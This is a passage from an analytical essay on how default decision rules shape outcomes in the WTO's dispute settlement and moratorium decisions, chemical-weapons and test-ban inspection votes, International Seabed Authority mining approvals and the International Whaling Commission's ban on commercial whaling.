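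The comparison is imperfect because the second case also relied on a new agreement on services, and the complainants now included the United States, which could hurt European exporters far more than Nicaragua could. The change of default still clearly affected the legal outcome, but it did much less to speed up compliance. Across all subjects, WTO members have adopted reports in more than 200 disputes and have never reached the consensus needed to reject one.

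### The step left under ordinary consensus

The drafters kept ordinary consensus for the other decisions of the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members meet to handle disputes. These decisions include appointments to the Appellate Body, which is supposed to have seven members serving four-year terms. Three of them hear each appeal.

In 2016 the United States refused a second term to a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, and from 2017 it blocked the process for choosing replacements. The remaining members' terms ran out, and on 10 December 2019 two of the last three expired, which left too few members to hear a new appeal. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

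A losing state can still appeal, and the members cannot adopt a panel's report until the appeal is over. Since there is nobody to hear the appeal, it never ends, and the reverse-consensus rule for adopting the report never applies. Lawyers call this appealing into the void. The United States did it within days of the loss of quorum, in a case India had brought over steel duties. In 2022 a panel upheld an EU complaint against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Indonesia appealed, and the ban stayed in place. By the end of 2024 about 30 appeals were pending.

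The losing party can therefore block a ruling again, roughly as it could under GATT, but it now has to appeal to do so. The parallel is not exact because panels still publish their findings, some losers choose not to appeal, and since 2021 EU law has allowed the EU to retaliate when an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing.

The United States objects to how the Appellate Body used its power. Successive administrations complained that it missed its 90-day deadline, treated its own earlier rulings as precedents and let its members finish cases after their terms had ended. Their main charge is that it created obligations governments had never accepted. At the meeting of 24 November 2026, the United States referred to 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports. It also rejected the argument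 that the Appellate Body should work normally while WTO members discuss reforming it.

Van den Bossche calls the American blockage of appointments to the Appellate Body an abuse of consensus, though as a former chair of that body he is not a neutral observer. The 1995 rules help explain the American complaint. Under GATT, a government that thought a ruling was wrong could refuse it. Under the new rules, members could correct the tribunal by adopting an official interpretation, which required three-quarters of all members if consensus failed. They have never adopted one. The only strong check a single government still had was to refuse to appoint anyone. But at the end of 2019 the United States also turned down a compromise decision, drafted by New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, that would have reaffirmed several of the limits it wanted. That makes it harder to see the blockage as only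 a bargaining tactic.

Van den Bossche writes that in April 2025 Colombia put forward the appointments proposal for the 86th time, on behalf of 130 members. These included the EU, which was also speaking for its 27 member states, so 157 of the 166 WTO members were in favour. By 24 November 2026 Colombia had made a 102nd attempt, on behalf of 132 members, which the United States also blocked.

At the same meeting, Brazil requested a panel to examine additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on its goods. The United States objected, which it can do only once. If Brazil asks again, the panel goes ahead unless Brazil itself joins a consensus to stop it. But if the United States loses, it can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

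Even the right to a panel depends on ordinary consensus, because members must first adopt the meeting's agenda that way. In 2021 the United States refused to adopt an agenda that included Venezuela's request for a panel on American sanctions. The meeting did not take place, so the rule that would have created the panel never applied.

### Two ways around the blockage

Some members use arbitration as a substitute, which the Dispute Settlement Understanding allows when the parties to a dispute agree to it. In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others promised in advance to use it for appeals among themselves. An award under this Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement binds the parties without a decision by the other members, so those members cannot block it. In the first award, in December 2022, arbitrators largely upheld a ruling against Colombia's duties on frozen chips from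 Europe. More than 50 members had joined by mid-2025, counting EU states separately. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not help in the many disputes that involve that country.

The other idea is to fill the vacancies by majority vote, which some trade lawyers have argued since 2017 would be lawful. Article IX allows a vote when consensus fails, and the Dispute Settlement Understanding requires members to fill vacancies as they arise. On this view, a government cannot use a procedural rule to stop all members from meeting a legal duty.

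The treaty text weighs against filling the Appellate Body's vacancies by vote. Article IX of the WTO Agreement allows a vote only where the treaties do not provide otherwise, and the Dispute Settlement Understanding requires the Dispute Settlement Body to decide by consensus. A footnote to Article IX confirms that this rule applies when the General Council meets as the Dispute Settlement Body. Supporters of a vote reply that the General Council could act in its own name instead. Even if that were lawful, the United States would deny the tribunal's authority, and every other member would see that it too could be outvoted. So far, supporters have chosen to repeat the same proposal every month instead of forcing a vote.

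### A moratorium that one member can end

A different default applies to duties on digital trade. In 1998 WTO members declared that they would continue not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software. They have had to renew this commitment periodically, usually at the ministerial conferences held about every two years (Jose 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*).

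Renewing the moratorium takes consensus, so any member can end it by refusing, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can end a measure that has a sunset clause. No member can cancel the moratorium between renewals.

The moratorium cost governments little in 1998, when companies delivered few products online. As digital trade grew, several developing countries came to see it as depriving them of tariff revenue and freedom to set their own policies. The renewal date also gave them something to bargain with. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal, and members reached agreement only in the last days of the conference. For the first time, they set a firm end date: the moratorium would expire on 31 March 2024 unless they extended it. In 2024 they renewed it until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and left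 out any mention of a further extension.

That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States first asked for a permanent moratorium, while Brazil and the ACP Group each proposed an extension to the following conference. India and South Africa dropped their demand that the moratorium expire. According to Jose, the final dispute was between the United States, which wanted an extension to the end of 2030, and Brazil and Türkiye, which wanted two years. The German broadcaster DW reports that Brazil also offered four years with a review halfway through, which would have left the two sides less than a year apart. They did not reach agreement, and the moratorium lapsed.

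The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames two members for blocking an agreement among the other 164. Kanth (2026), in *MC14*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that many countries blamed the United States for demanding too much. The American count may well be right about who objected on the last night, but it is less informative about what the 164 wanted, because many of them would presumably have accepted two years as readily as nearly five.

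The conference also had few ministers left by the end. In a paper circulated in September and quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), Cameroon complained that most ministers leave after about two days, before the decisions begin. Their absence does not prevent a decision under consensus, but it removes the people with the most authority to compromise.

The moratorium had lapsed twice before, after conferences collapsed over other subjects in 1999 and 2003, although DW called the 2026 lapse the first since 1998. Members restored the moratorium in 2001 and 2004, and Jose notes that neither lapse came from a dispute about the moratorium itself. The 2026 lapse did, and it has lasted. In May Türkiye announced that it would no longer oppose a temporary extension, but Brazil held out, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting*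 (2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the General Council again took no decision in October.

The practical effect has been small so far. The moratorium was a political promise that members could not enforce through dispute settlement, and duties on downloads are hard to collect. No member imposed such duties while the moratorium was in force, although Indonesia created a tariff category for some digital goods. Since 8 May 2026, a group of 23 members has promised not to charge these duties on one another. A larger group of 67 has decided to start applying an agreement on electronic commerce that includes a lasting ban on the duties among its parties.

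Members could probably have saved the moratorium by voting. Extending it was an ordinary decision, so once consensus failed, Article IX would have allowed a majority of the votes cast to approve it. If the American figures are right, the vote would have been about 164 to 2, but the majority let the moratorium lapse rather than set a precedent for voting.

### Agreements that only some members want

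The other decision blocked in Yaoundé could not have been passed by a vote. Some members have negotiated "plurilateral" agreements, which would bind only themselves. They can apply these outside the organization without anyone's permission, but Article X allows one to be added to the WTO's own rules "exclusively by consensus".

In February 2024, the 126 parties to the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, 90 of them developing countries, first asked to add it to the WTO's agreements. The agreement is meant to make it easier for foreign companies to invest in poorer countries. India blocked the request, although the agreement would place no obligations on it. India objects to negotiations that not all members have approved, and wants members to deal with older promises to developing countries first. South Africa and Türkiye later also opposed the request.

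By the Yaoundé conference, the agreement had 129 supporters and only India opposed it, according to Bruegel's *EU policy on the World Trade Organization* (2026). It still did not pass. India's critics find it absurd that a state can stop others from accepting rules that do not apply to it. But India's position has some logic. If any large group can add its own agreement, members that dislike the subject may find the rules already set by the time they want to join. They also lose a way to get attention for their own demands.

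The e-commerce agreement is outside too. At the General Council in October 2026, the United States criticized WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala for agreeing to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps the signed text and records who has joined. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the EU defended her right to do so.

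### Reforming the rule by consensus

Naidu reviewed the proposals on decision-making that members had made by mid-2026 and found that all of them affirmed consensus, though many also suggested ways to limit it. The EU wants an objection to count for less when the objector would have no obligations and its interests would not suffer. Argentina would let a large enough group add its agreement to the WTO's rules unless an objector proved in writing that a vital national interest was at stake. The United States would let such agreements operate outside the organization for a fixed period and then bring them in if enough members had joined. Australia suggests keeping full consensus for fundamental decisions and using a weaker test for administrative ones.

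The African Group, the ACP Group, the least-developed countries and India defend the present text. Naidu works for the South Centre, a research organization of developing countries, and the note is plainly sympathetic to them. But it is hard to dispute the note's main legal point that changing the consensus rule, or the rule on adding plurilateral agreements, would take an amendment that every member accepts. Two-thirds of members could send the amendment to governments, but any one government could then block it by never accepting it. Members cannot avoid this by reinterpreting the text with a three-quarters vote, because the treaty forbids interpretations that undermine the amendment rules.

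Australia makes the boldest claim, which also needs the least legal change. It argues that members can already lawfully vote when consensus fails, so the veto on ordinary decisions is only a custom. The treaty's text supports this, but someone would still have to call the first vote, and a majority would have to be willing to outvote the other members. Voting would not help the investment agreement, where the treaty rules it out, and probably would not help the Appellate Body.

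Talks continue under four ambassadors, one of whom, Katsuro Nagai of Japan, is responsible for decision-making. In October 2026 that group discussed proposals from China, India and the United Kingdom (WTO, 2026). India's latest paper proposes safeguards for plurilateral agreements, which may mean it could accept some under the right conditions. Smaller delegations complain that they have too many meetings to attend. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found many ideas in the ambassadors' reports but little sign of agreement. Members hope for some result at the next ministerial conference, in 2028, but adopting it will require consensus.

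## Weapons inspections and seabed mining: actions that proceed unless a large majority objects

WTO members adopt a dispute ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Two other treaties use a weaker version of this default, under which an action goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies it to inspections of suspected weapons sites, which helps states that want to check on their rivals. A 1994 agreement applies it to mining on the deep seabed, which helps mining companies even if most governments would prefer to wait.

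### The same opinions in two councils

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another member of cheating can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site the other controls. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must carry it out unless its Executive Council objects. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the Council 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, which requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members. The Council has 41 members, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020), so the threshold is 31 votes. Those members must also consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, so doubts about the evidence are not enough.

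Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection can begin only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it.

Governments negotiated both treaties in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, finishing one in 1992 and the other in 1996. In both councils, each member has one vote, and abstaining has the same effect as being absent. These similarities make this about as close to a controlled comparison as treaties offer. The table applies the same division of opinion to each council, rounded to whole votes.

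| Share for / against / abstaining | Chemical weapons council (31 of 41 to stop) | Test-ban council (30 of 51 to start) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 / 0 percent | 33 vote to stop: no inspection | 10 vote to start: no inspection |
| 40 / 60 / 0 percent | 25 vote to stop: inspection | 20 vote to start: no inspection |
| 55 / 45 / 0 percent | 18 vote to stop: inspection | 28 vote to start: no inspection |
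| 30 / 30 / 40 percent | 12 vote to stop: inspection | 15 vote to start: no inspection |
| 60 / 40 / 0 percent | 16 vote to stop: inspection | 31 vote to start: inspection |

On the chemical weapons council, 11 members (27 percent) can keep an inspection going by refusing to stop it. On the test-ban council, it takes 30 members (59 percent) to start one. An inspection with support between those two levels would go ahead under the first rule but not under the second.

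Neither treaty lets the accuser or the accused vote. Excluding both states still favours the default in each council, because the thresholds do not fall. If both sit on the chemical weapons council, the accused loses a vote it would have cast to stop the inspection, and its supporters must find 31 votes among the other 39 members. If both sit on the test-ban council, the accuser loses a vote it would have cast to start an inspection, and needs 30 votes from the other 49 members.

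The rules also give power to different groups. Western states hold ten seats on the chemical weapons council. If one of them requests an inspection of another Council member, the other nine can keep the Council from blocking it without outside help. The African and Asian groups hold nine seats each, so either would need the support of one member from outside the group to do the same.

No region has enough seats on the test-ban council to approve or block an inspection alone. The treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organization preparing for the treaty to take effect, divides the seats among six regions. Africa has ten seats, North America and Western Europe ten, and Latin America and the Caribbean nine. These three groups, the largest, have 29 votes together, one short of the 30 needed to approve an inspection. The three smallest groups have 22, exactly enough to block one. Any three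 regions voting together can therefore block an inspection, while approval requires votes from at least four.

The contrast may come partly from differences between the inspections. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. A test-ban inspection can last 60 days, or 130 with an extension, and cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. The extension and any drilling each require a further vote by a majority of all members. A government could reasonably let the short inspection go ahead unless the council stops it (a red-light rule) but insist on prior approval for the long one (a green-light rule).

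### Who wanted which rule

In the test-ban talks, states divided largely according to whether they expected to request inspections or to be inspected. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, the United States and most Western delegations wanted inspections to proceed unless the council voted to stop them (a red-light rule), ideally with a majority needed to do so. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and a number of non-aligned states wanted inspections to require approval by two-thirds or three-quarters of the council (a green-light rule). They feared that rivals would use inspections to harass them or spy on their military sites. The United States replied that evidence could disappear while governments argued.

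Iran and Australia each drafted a model treaty that divided an inspection into a short first phase and a more intrusive second one. Under Iran's draft, the first phase would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objected, the same share as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Australia's draft, it would go ahead unless two-thirds objected, provided that the request relied on the treaty's own monitoring network. A request that relied only on a state's own intelligence would need two-thirds to vote in favour.

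Both drafts then required a two-thirds vote to begin the second phase. As inspectors asked for more access, the procedure would have switched from red light, where an inspection proceeds unless members vote to stop it, to green light, where it needs their approval. The final treaty reverses this order at its main stages. An inspection needs approval to start, but it continues after the progress report unless members vote to stop it.

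Australia's distinction between kinds of evidence reflected a second dispute, over whether inspections could be based on national intelligence. Few countries had advanced spy satellites, and China and Pakistan argued that allowing such evidence would put everyone else at a disadvantage. The United States called the issue a "treaty breaker" because it expected its military and intelligence agencies to oppose ratification if the treaty excluded such evidence. China eventually accepted it and tried instead to raise the voting threshold. The 30-vote rule therefore seems to have been partly a concession to China in return for accepting this evidence.

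In May 1996 the Dutch chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a green-light rule, under which an inspection would need a simple majority of the council, 26 of 51 votes, to start. The American delegation complained that this was too strict but indicated that it could accept it. Its own proposal required 26 votes to stop an inspection. The two rules would give different results only when members abstained or could not vote, though many might abstain on an accusation against a powerful state.

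China rejected the simple majority, arguing that launching an inspection was plainly a matter of substance, for which the treaty required two-thirds. By June, Britain, France, Russia and China were willing to accept three-fifths, but the United States refused to go above a majority. China then made clear that it could not sign the treaty without a higher threshold. In August, China and the United States settled on 30 votes, just under three-fifths. The Acronym Institute notes that Ramaker presented this as a procedural modification, although it was the only substantive change to his June text.

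### What states have done with these rules

The test-ban treaty is not in force, so the council that would vote on inspections does not exist. The treaty can take effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. At the end of 2025, nine of those ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China, whose bargain had set the voting threshold for inspections, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network already operates and can reliably detect all but the smallest test explosions, according to the Open Nuclear Network (2024), but inspections have been carried out only as exercises.

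The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, but its red-light rule has no record of use either. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments had instead asked the OPCW for other kinds of missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

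States have had reason to use the procedure. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International asked why the United States, if it knew enough about these sites to bomb them, had not asked for inspectors to search them.

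Fear of losing the vote is not a convincing answer. In July 2020 the Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to condemn Syria after investigators found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Under the red-light rule, Syria's supporters would have needed 31 votes to stop an inspection, and they would have had only 12 even if everyone who abstained had joined them.

A government has other reasons not to request an inspection. It must submit information supporting its suspicion, which may expose its intelligence sources. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence, even if it has only moved the evidence. The Council can examine afterwards whether the request was abusive and whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. Because the rule makes every member equally easy to inspect, a state that uses it against a rival may provoke a request in return.

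A red-light rule also cannot guarantee that inspectors reach the site. The inspected state can negotiate over what they see, and it can wait up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them inside. Many states have not made the arrangements a quick visit requires. By the end of May 2025, 51 had not told the OPCW which airports or other entry points inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies.

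In two recent disputes, states have used a milder procedure in the same article of the convention. Any member can ask the Council, without a vote, to obtain an explanation from another member, which must answer within ten days. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom made such a request to Russia on 5 March 2026. Russia replied eight days later, and France sent a further letter in May, which OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) passed on to the Council. A member that is not satisfied with the answer can ask for more information or a special session of the Council, but the procedure does not itself get inspectors into a country.

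The other dispute concerns Sudan, whose army denies accusations that it used chlorine in the country's civil war. In September 2026 the *Washington Post* published material describing an alleged stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that experts the newspaper consulted found the material credible but cautioned that confirming it would require access to sites and witnesses. A challenge inspection is meant to provide that access.

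So far, though, the reported response has been more cautious. In November the head of the OPCW said that some members had asked for clarification and that the organization had offered Sudan technical help, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Sudan sits on the Council until May 2027, but it could not vote on an inspection of its own territory.

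The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but the record would not show this. The red-light rule removes only the need to win other governments' votes, and does not make a reluctant state more willing to accuse another.

### How the Seabed Authority approves a mining plan

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, where companies hope to collect mineral lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Each company needs a member state to sponsor it and must submit a plan of work for exploration or mining. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission examines the plan first. The 36-member Council, which makes most of the Authority's important decisions, elects the experts who serve on the Commission. The Commission can decide by a simple majority and usually meets in private.

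When the Commission recommends a plan, the Council approves it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each of four groups called chambers, vote to reject it. This rule comes from a 1994 agreement that changed how states apply the seabed part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. If the Council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

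The chambers group states by their economic interests. According to Forethought, one contains four large consumers of the kinds of minerals found on the seabed, one contains four large investors in seabed mining, and one contains four exporters of the same minerals. The last chamber contains the developing states among the other 24 members.

A majority in a chamber of four is three, so two members of that chamber, such as two investors, can block the rejection of a plan even if the other 34 members of the Council vote to reject it. Without the chambers, it would take 13 members to block a rejection if all 36 voted.

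The threshold depends on the Commission's recommendation. If the Commission opposes a plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve it, but only under the usual rule for matters of substance, which requires two-thirds of the votes and no majority against the plan in any chamber. The plan then needs 24 supporters if every Council member votes, whereas a plan the Commission recommends can pass with two.

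| Council decision | Threshold | Smallest group that can block it if all 36 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a plan that the Commission recommends | Two-thirds of those voting, with a majority in every chamber | Two members of a chamber of four |
| Approve a plan that the Commission does not recommend | Two-thirds of those voting, with no chamber's majority opposed | Three members of a chamber of four |
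| Order an emergency halt to mining | Two-thirds of those voting, with no chamber's majority opposed | Three members of a chamber of four |
| Adopt mining regulations | Consensus | Any one member |

The Authority is an unusually clear example of a body in which it is easier to start an activity than to stop it. A recommended mining plan needs no votes in favour to begin. The Council can order a company to suspend work that threatens serious harm to the marine environment, but this emergency order needs a two-thirds vote, so a third of the Council plus one member could keep a harmful operation going.

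No state had tested this by the end of 2025, because the Authority had not yet approved any mining. It had issued about 30 exploration contracts under the same approval rule. The Council seems never to have rejected an exploration plan that the Commission recommended.

### Why the drafters made approval the default

Approval by default predates the 1994 agreement. Under the original 1982 convention, once the Commission had recommended a plan, the Council could ultimately reject it only by consensus, not counting the states that had applied or were sponsoring the applicant. WTO members later adopted a similar rule, reverse consensus, for trade disputes. The 1994 agreement made rejection easier on paper and dropped the exclusion of sponsors, so a state can vote on the plan of a company it sponsors. In weapons inspections, by contrast, an accused state cannot vote on an inspection of its own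 territory.

Supporters of this default argued that investors needed a predictable right of access. A company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars surveying the seabed before it was ready to mine, and would have little reason to do so if governments could reject a technically sound plan for political reasons. Developing countries were a majority of the states in the negotiations, and some of them mined the same metals on land.

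The Reagan administration refused to sign the 1982 convention anyway. It objected to limits on seabed production and to rules that could force companies to share their technology. It also thought the United States would have too little influence in the Council, given how much of the money and expertise it had. In the early 1990s, governments rewrote the seabed rules, largely to win over the United States and other industrial countries. The new text dropped the production limits and compulsory technology transfers, and created the chambers. It also reserved a seat among the consumers for the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States.

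The United States still has not joined, so if the drafters chose approval by default partly to bring it in, that has not worked. The Clinton administration accepted the chambers and signed the agreement in 1994, but the Senate never consented. Opponents there have objected to paying royalties through an international body and to giving that body authority over American companies, whatever its voting rules. Forethought's explanation, that the United States has not joined because it failed to get weighted voting, is therefore too simple.

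### Regulations by consensus and the two-year clause

Before companies can mine under ordinary conditions, the Council has to adopt regulations on matters such as royalties, environmental protection and inspection by consensus, so any of its 36 members can block them. The drafters thus made it very hard both to agree on the rules for mining and to refuse a particular mine.

The negotiators of the 1994 agreement on seabed mining saw that a hostile member could get around the two-thirds majority needed to reject a mining plan. The Council of the International Seabed Authority adopts regulations by consensus, so one member could block them, and without regulations no company could apply to mine. The agreement therefore allows any member state that sponsors a company intending to apply to request that the Council finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and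 an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan on the basis of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and whatever rules it already has.

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, invoked the clause in June 2021. It was sponsoring a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wanted to mine between Hawaii and Mexico. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with no regulations adopted. The Council had no pending application to consider, and mining did not begin.

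The Council had been working on the regulations at its own pace until one of the world's smallest states used the deadline to make all its members hurry. In July 2023 the Council set a new target of 2025 and stated that companies should not mine until the regulations were in place. That statement carried political weight, but it did not cancel the clause. The Council missed the new target too. In July 2025 it finished another reading of the draft but left many of the hardest questions open.

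Members also disagree about what the clause requires. Some read "consider and provisionally approve" as an instruction to approve. Others stress "consider" and argue that the Council can refuse a plan that would damage the environment. The second reading seems more sensible, since considering a plan would have little point if the Council had to accept it. But even on that reading, if the Commission recommended the plan, opponents would need two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber to reject it. It is also unclear how much the Commission could require of an applicant without regulations in place.

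### The campaign for a moratorium

Palau, Fiji and Samoa launched an alliance for a moratorium in June 2022, a year after Nauru's request. They argued that scientists knew too little about life on the deep seabed to judge what mining would destroy. France went further and called for a ban. By mid-2025, at least 37 states supported a ban, a moratorium or some other pause.

That was less than a quarter of the Authority's members, which then numbered 170 including the European Union. The Assembly, in which all members sit, can set general policy by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but on subjects the Council also handles, it has to act on the Council's recommendations. The campaign therefore could not hope to impose a moratorium by vote, as the whaling commission did in 1982. Getting a debate was also difficult. In 2023 China objected to putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda and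 kept it off for that session.

Any Council member that supports a pause can block the regulations by preventing consensus. But under the two-year clause, the Council cannot ignore an application just because there are no regulations, and a mine approved without them might operate under weaker environmental rules. A state that wants to protect the seabed must therefore either help write regulations it dislikes or risk a company applying without them.

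The gamble has worked so far within the Authority. The default has favoured applicants since 1994, but by the end of 2025 it had not attracted any applications to mine. Lenders and investors want to know what royalties a mine will pay and who is liable for damage, and a provisional approval that opponents could challenge in court would give them little information about either.

### American permits outside the Authority

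The Metals Company had planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025 but turned to the United States instead. On 24 April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law that predates the convention. Five days later, the company's American subsidiary applied for a permit.

The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state could license mining in the area on its own. China and France, among other governments, also criticized the order. The United States holds that a state outside the convention is free to mine the high seas, as it is to fish there. Most other governments hold that the ban on claiming the international seabed now binds everyone. In July 2025 the Council asked the Commission to examine whether companies with exploration contracts were meeting their obligations, an inquiry plainly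 aimed at those seeking American permits.

In January 2026 the United States changed its procedure so that a company could apply for exploration and mining rights together, and The Metals Company applied again under the new rules. The 1994 agreement still governs any plan that a company brings to the Authority, but the American option weakens the Authority's bargaining position. If the Council makes its regulations too strict or takes too long over them, a company can now threaten to seek an American permit instead, and the Council has no vote on those permits.

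### Whom approval by default empowered

The rule most obviously benefits applicants. A company with a sponsor and a favourable recommendation needs only enough votes in one chamber to prevent a rejection, so it does not have to persuade most of the Council that mining is a good idea.

Sponsoring states gain as well, and a very small one gains as much as a large one. Nauru could start the two-year clock without asking any other government. If votes had been weighted by economic size or contributions to the Authority's budget, it would have had almost no influence. The company also gains because it can look for another sponsor if it dislikes one government's conditions.

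The Commission has perhaps gained the most. A proposal normally needs two-thirds of the Council to pass, but if a simple majority of the Commission's experts recommends it, the Council needs two-thirds to stop it. The experts are supposed to act independently, but governments nominate them, and they usually meet in private, so outsiders can't easily check how they reach a recommendation. The inspectors under the test-ban treaty would have a similar power to change the default by recommending an end to an inspection, though they would be recommending that their own work stop.

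Countries that export the same metals from mines on land have their own chamber because seabed mining could undercut them. In an ordinary vote, three of its four members can block a proposal that threatens their interests. But when the Council votes on whether to reject a recommended plan, the chamber can only block the rejection, so the exporters cannot use it to stop a competitor's mine, even if all four want to.

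## The International Whaling Commission: a ban that takes three-quarters to lift

In the 1970s, opponents of commercial whaling lacked the votes to ban it, as supporters of a moratorium on seabed mining do now. In 1982, the whaling opponents persuaded the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to set every commercial catch limit at zero. Adopting that ban took three-quarters of the votes cast, and lifting it would take the same share. The threshold depends on the type of decision and is the same whether the decision restricts or permits whaling, so it made the ban hard to adopt and now makes it hard to lift.

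### Three-quarters, and a right to object

Governments created the Commission under a 1946 convention to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. Each member has one vote. The Schedule, a set of rules attached to the convention, contains the catch limits, hunting seasons and sanctuaries. Changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes cast, while passing a resolution, which does not change it, takes a simple majority (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024*, 2024). Abstentions do not count in either case.

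A change to the Schedule takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies its members. If a member objects within that time, the others get more time to object, and the change then binds only the members that did not object. In an early case, Australia's objection to a rule on sperm whales arrived four days before the deadline, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention* (1951). A government cannot object after the deadline, even if it changes its mind years later.

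### The 1982 vote

A proposal for a moratorium won a majority in 1973, by 8 votes to 5 with one abstention, but fell well short of the required three-quarters. Whaling remained legal for another nine years, though members cut many catch limits and protected some species completely.

Opponents of whaling then brought in new members. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, describes most of the states that joined between 1976 and 1982 as wealthy countries with no whaling industry. Several small developing states, including Seychelles, Saint Lucia and Antigua and Barbuda, also joined in those years and voted for the ban.

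In July 1982 the Commission adopted the ban by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. The 25 votes were 78 percent of those cast, and the ban needed 24. It would have failed if two of the abstaining states had voted against it.

The zero limits applied from the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coasts, which gave whaling companies more than three years to wind down. The Commission promised to keep reviewing the limits based on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, it would assess how the ban had affected whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

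The zero limits had no end date, so they stayed in force without any vote to extend them, although Dippel writes that the ban was to run for five years and that members extended it in 1990. Supporters therefore needed only more than a quarter of the votes to keep the ban, whereas a sunset clause would have required them to win three-quarters to renew it. With 32 votes cast, as in 1982, nine states could block either the ban or its repeal. The Commission now has 89 members (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). If they all voted, 23 could keep the ban against the other 66.

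The review produced a method for setting catch limits, but it did not lead to any catches. The Commission's scientists designed a formula that calculates a safe catch from past catches and estimates of the whale population, and sets the catch at zero for badly depleted stocks. When the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chairman of the Scientific Committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. Members accepted the formula in 1994 but decided not to use it until they had agreed on a system of inspection. Talks on that system broke down in 2006.

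Indigenous communities that hunt whales for food are exempt from the ban, but their quotas used to expire every few years, and renewing them took three-quarters of the votes. In May 2002, Japan and its allies blocked the quota for bowhead whales off Alaska and the Russian Far East, leaving it one vote short. Japan was angry that members had again refused its own coastal communities a quota. Members restored the bowhead quota that October, and in 2018 they agreed that such quotas would renew automatically if certain conditions were met.

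### Recruitment and the one-vote majority of 2006

Both sides continued to recruit members. Dippel counts about 40 members in 1991 and 70 in 2006. Nearly all the newcomers on Japan's side received foreign aid, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali. Those on the other side were mostly European, and some, such as Luxembourg, were also landlocked. British diplomats reportedly persuaded many countries to join, though apparently not with aid.

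In June 2006, Japan's side won its first important vote in decades. Members meeting in St Kitts and Nevis voted 33 to 32 to adopt the St Kitts and Nevis Declaration, which described the ban as no longer necessary. *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a campaigners' press release on Scoop, called this a historic sea change.

The declaration was a resolution, so it did not change any catch limits. With 65 votes cast, lifting the ban would have required 49. Even the majority was fragile. At the same meeting, Japan lost a vote on a small coastal catch by 30 to 31 and another on secret ballots by 30 to 33.

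### The evidence on aid and votes

For decades, people have accused Japan of buying these votes. In 2000, members defeated a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Pacific, and Dominica's fisheries minister, Atherton Martin, resigned over his country's part in the defeat. He accused Japan of "international extortion", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. A year later, Masayuki Komatsu, a Japanese fisheries official, told Australian television that Japan had no military power to use abroad and relied on diplomacy and development aid instead, IPS reported.

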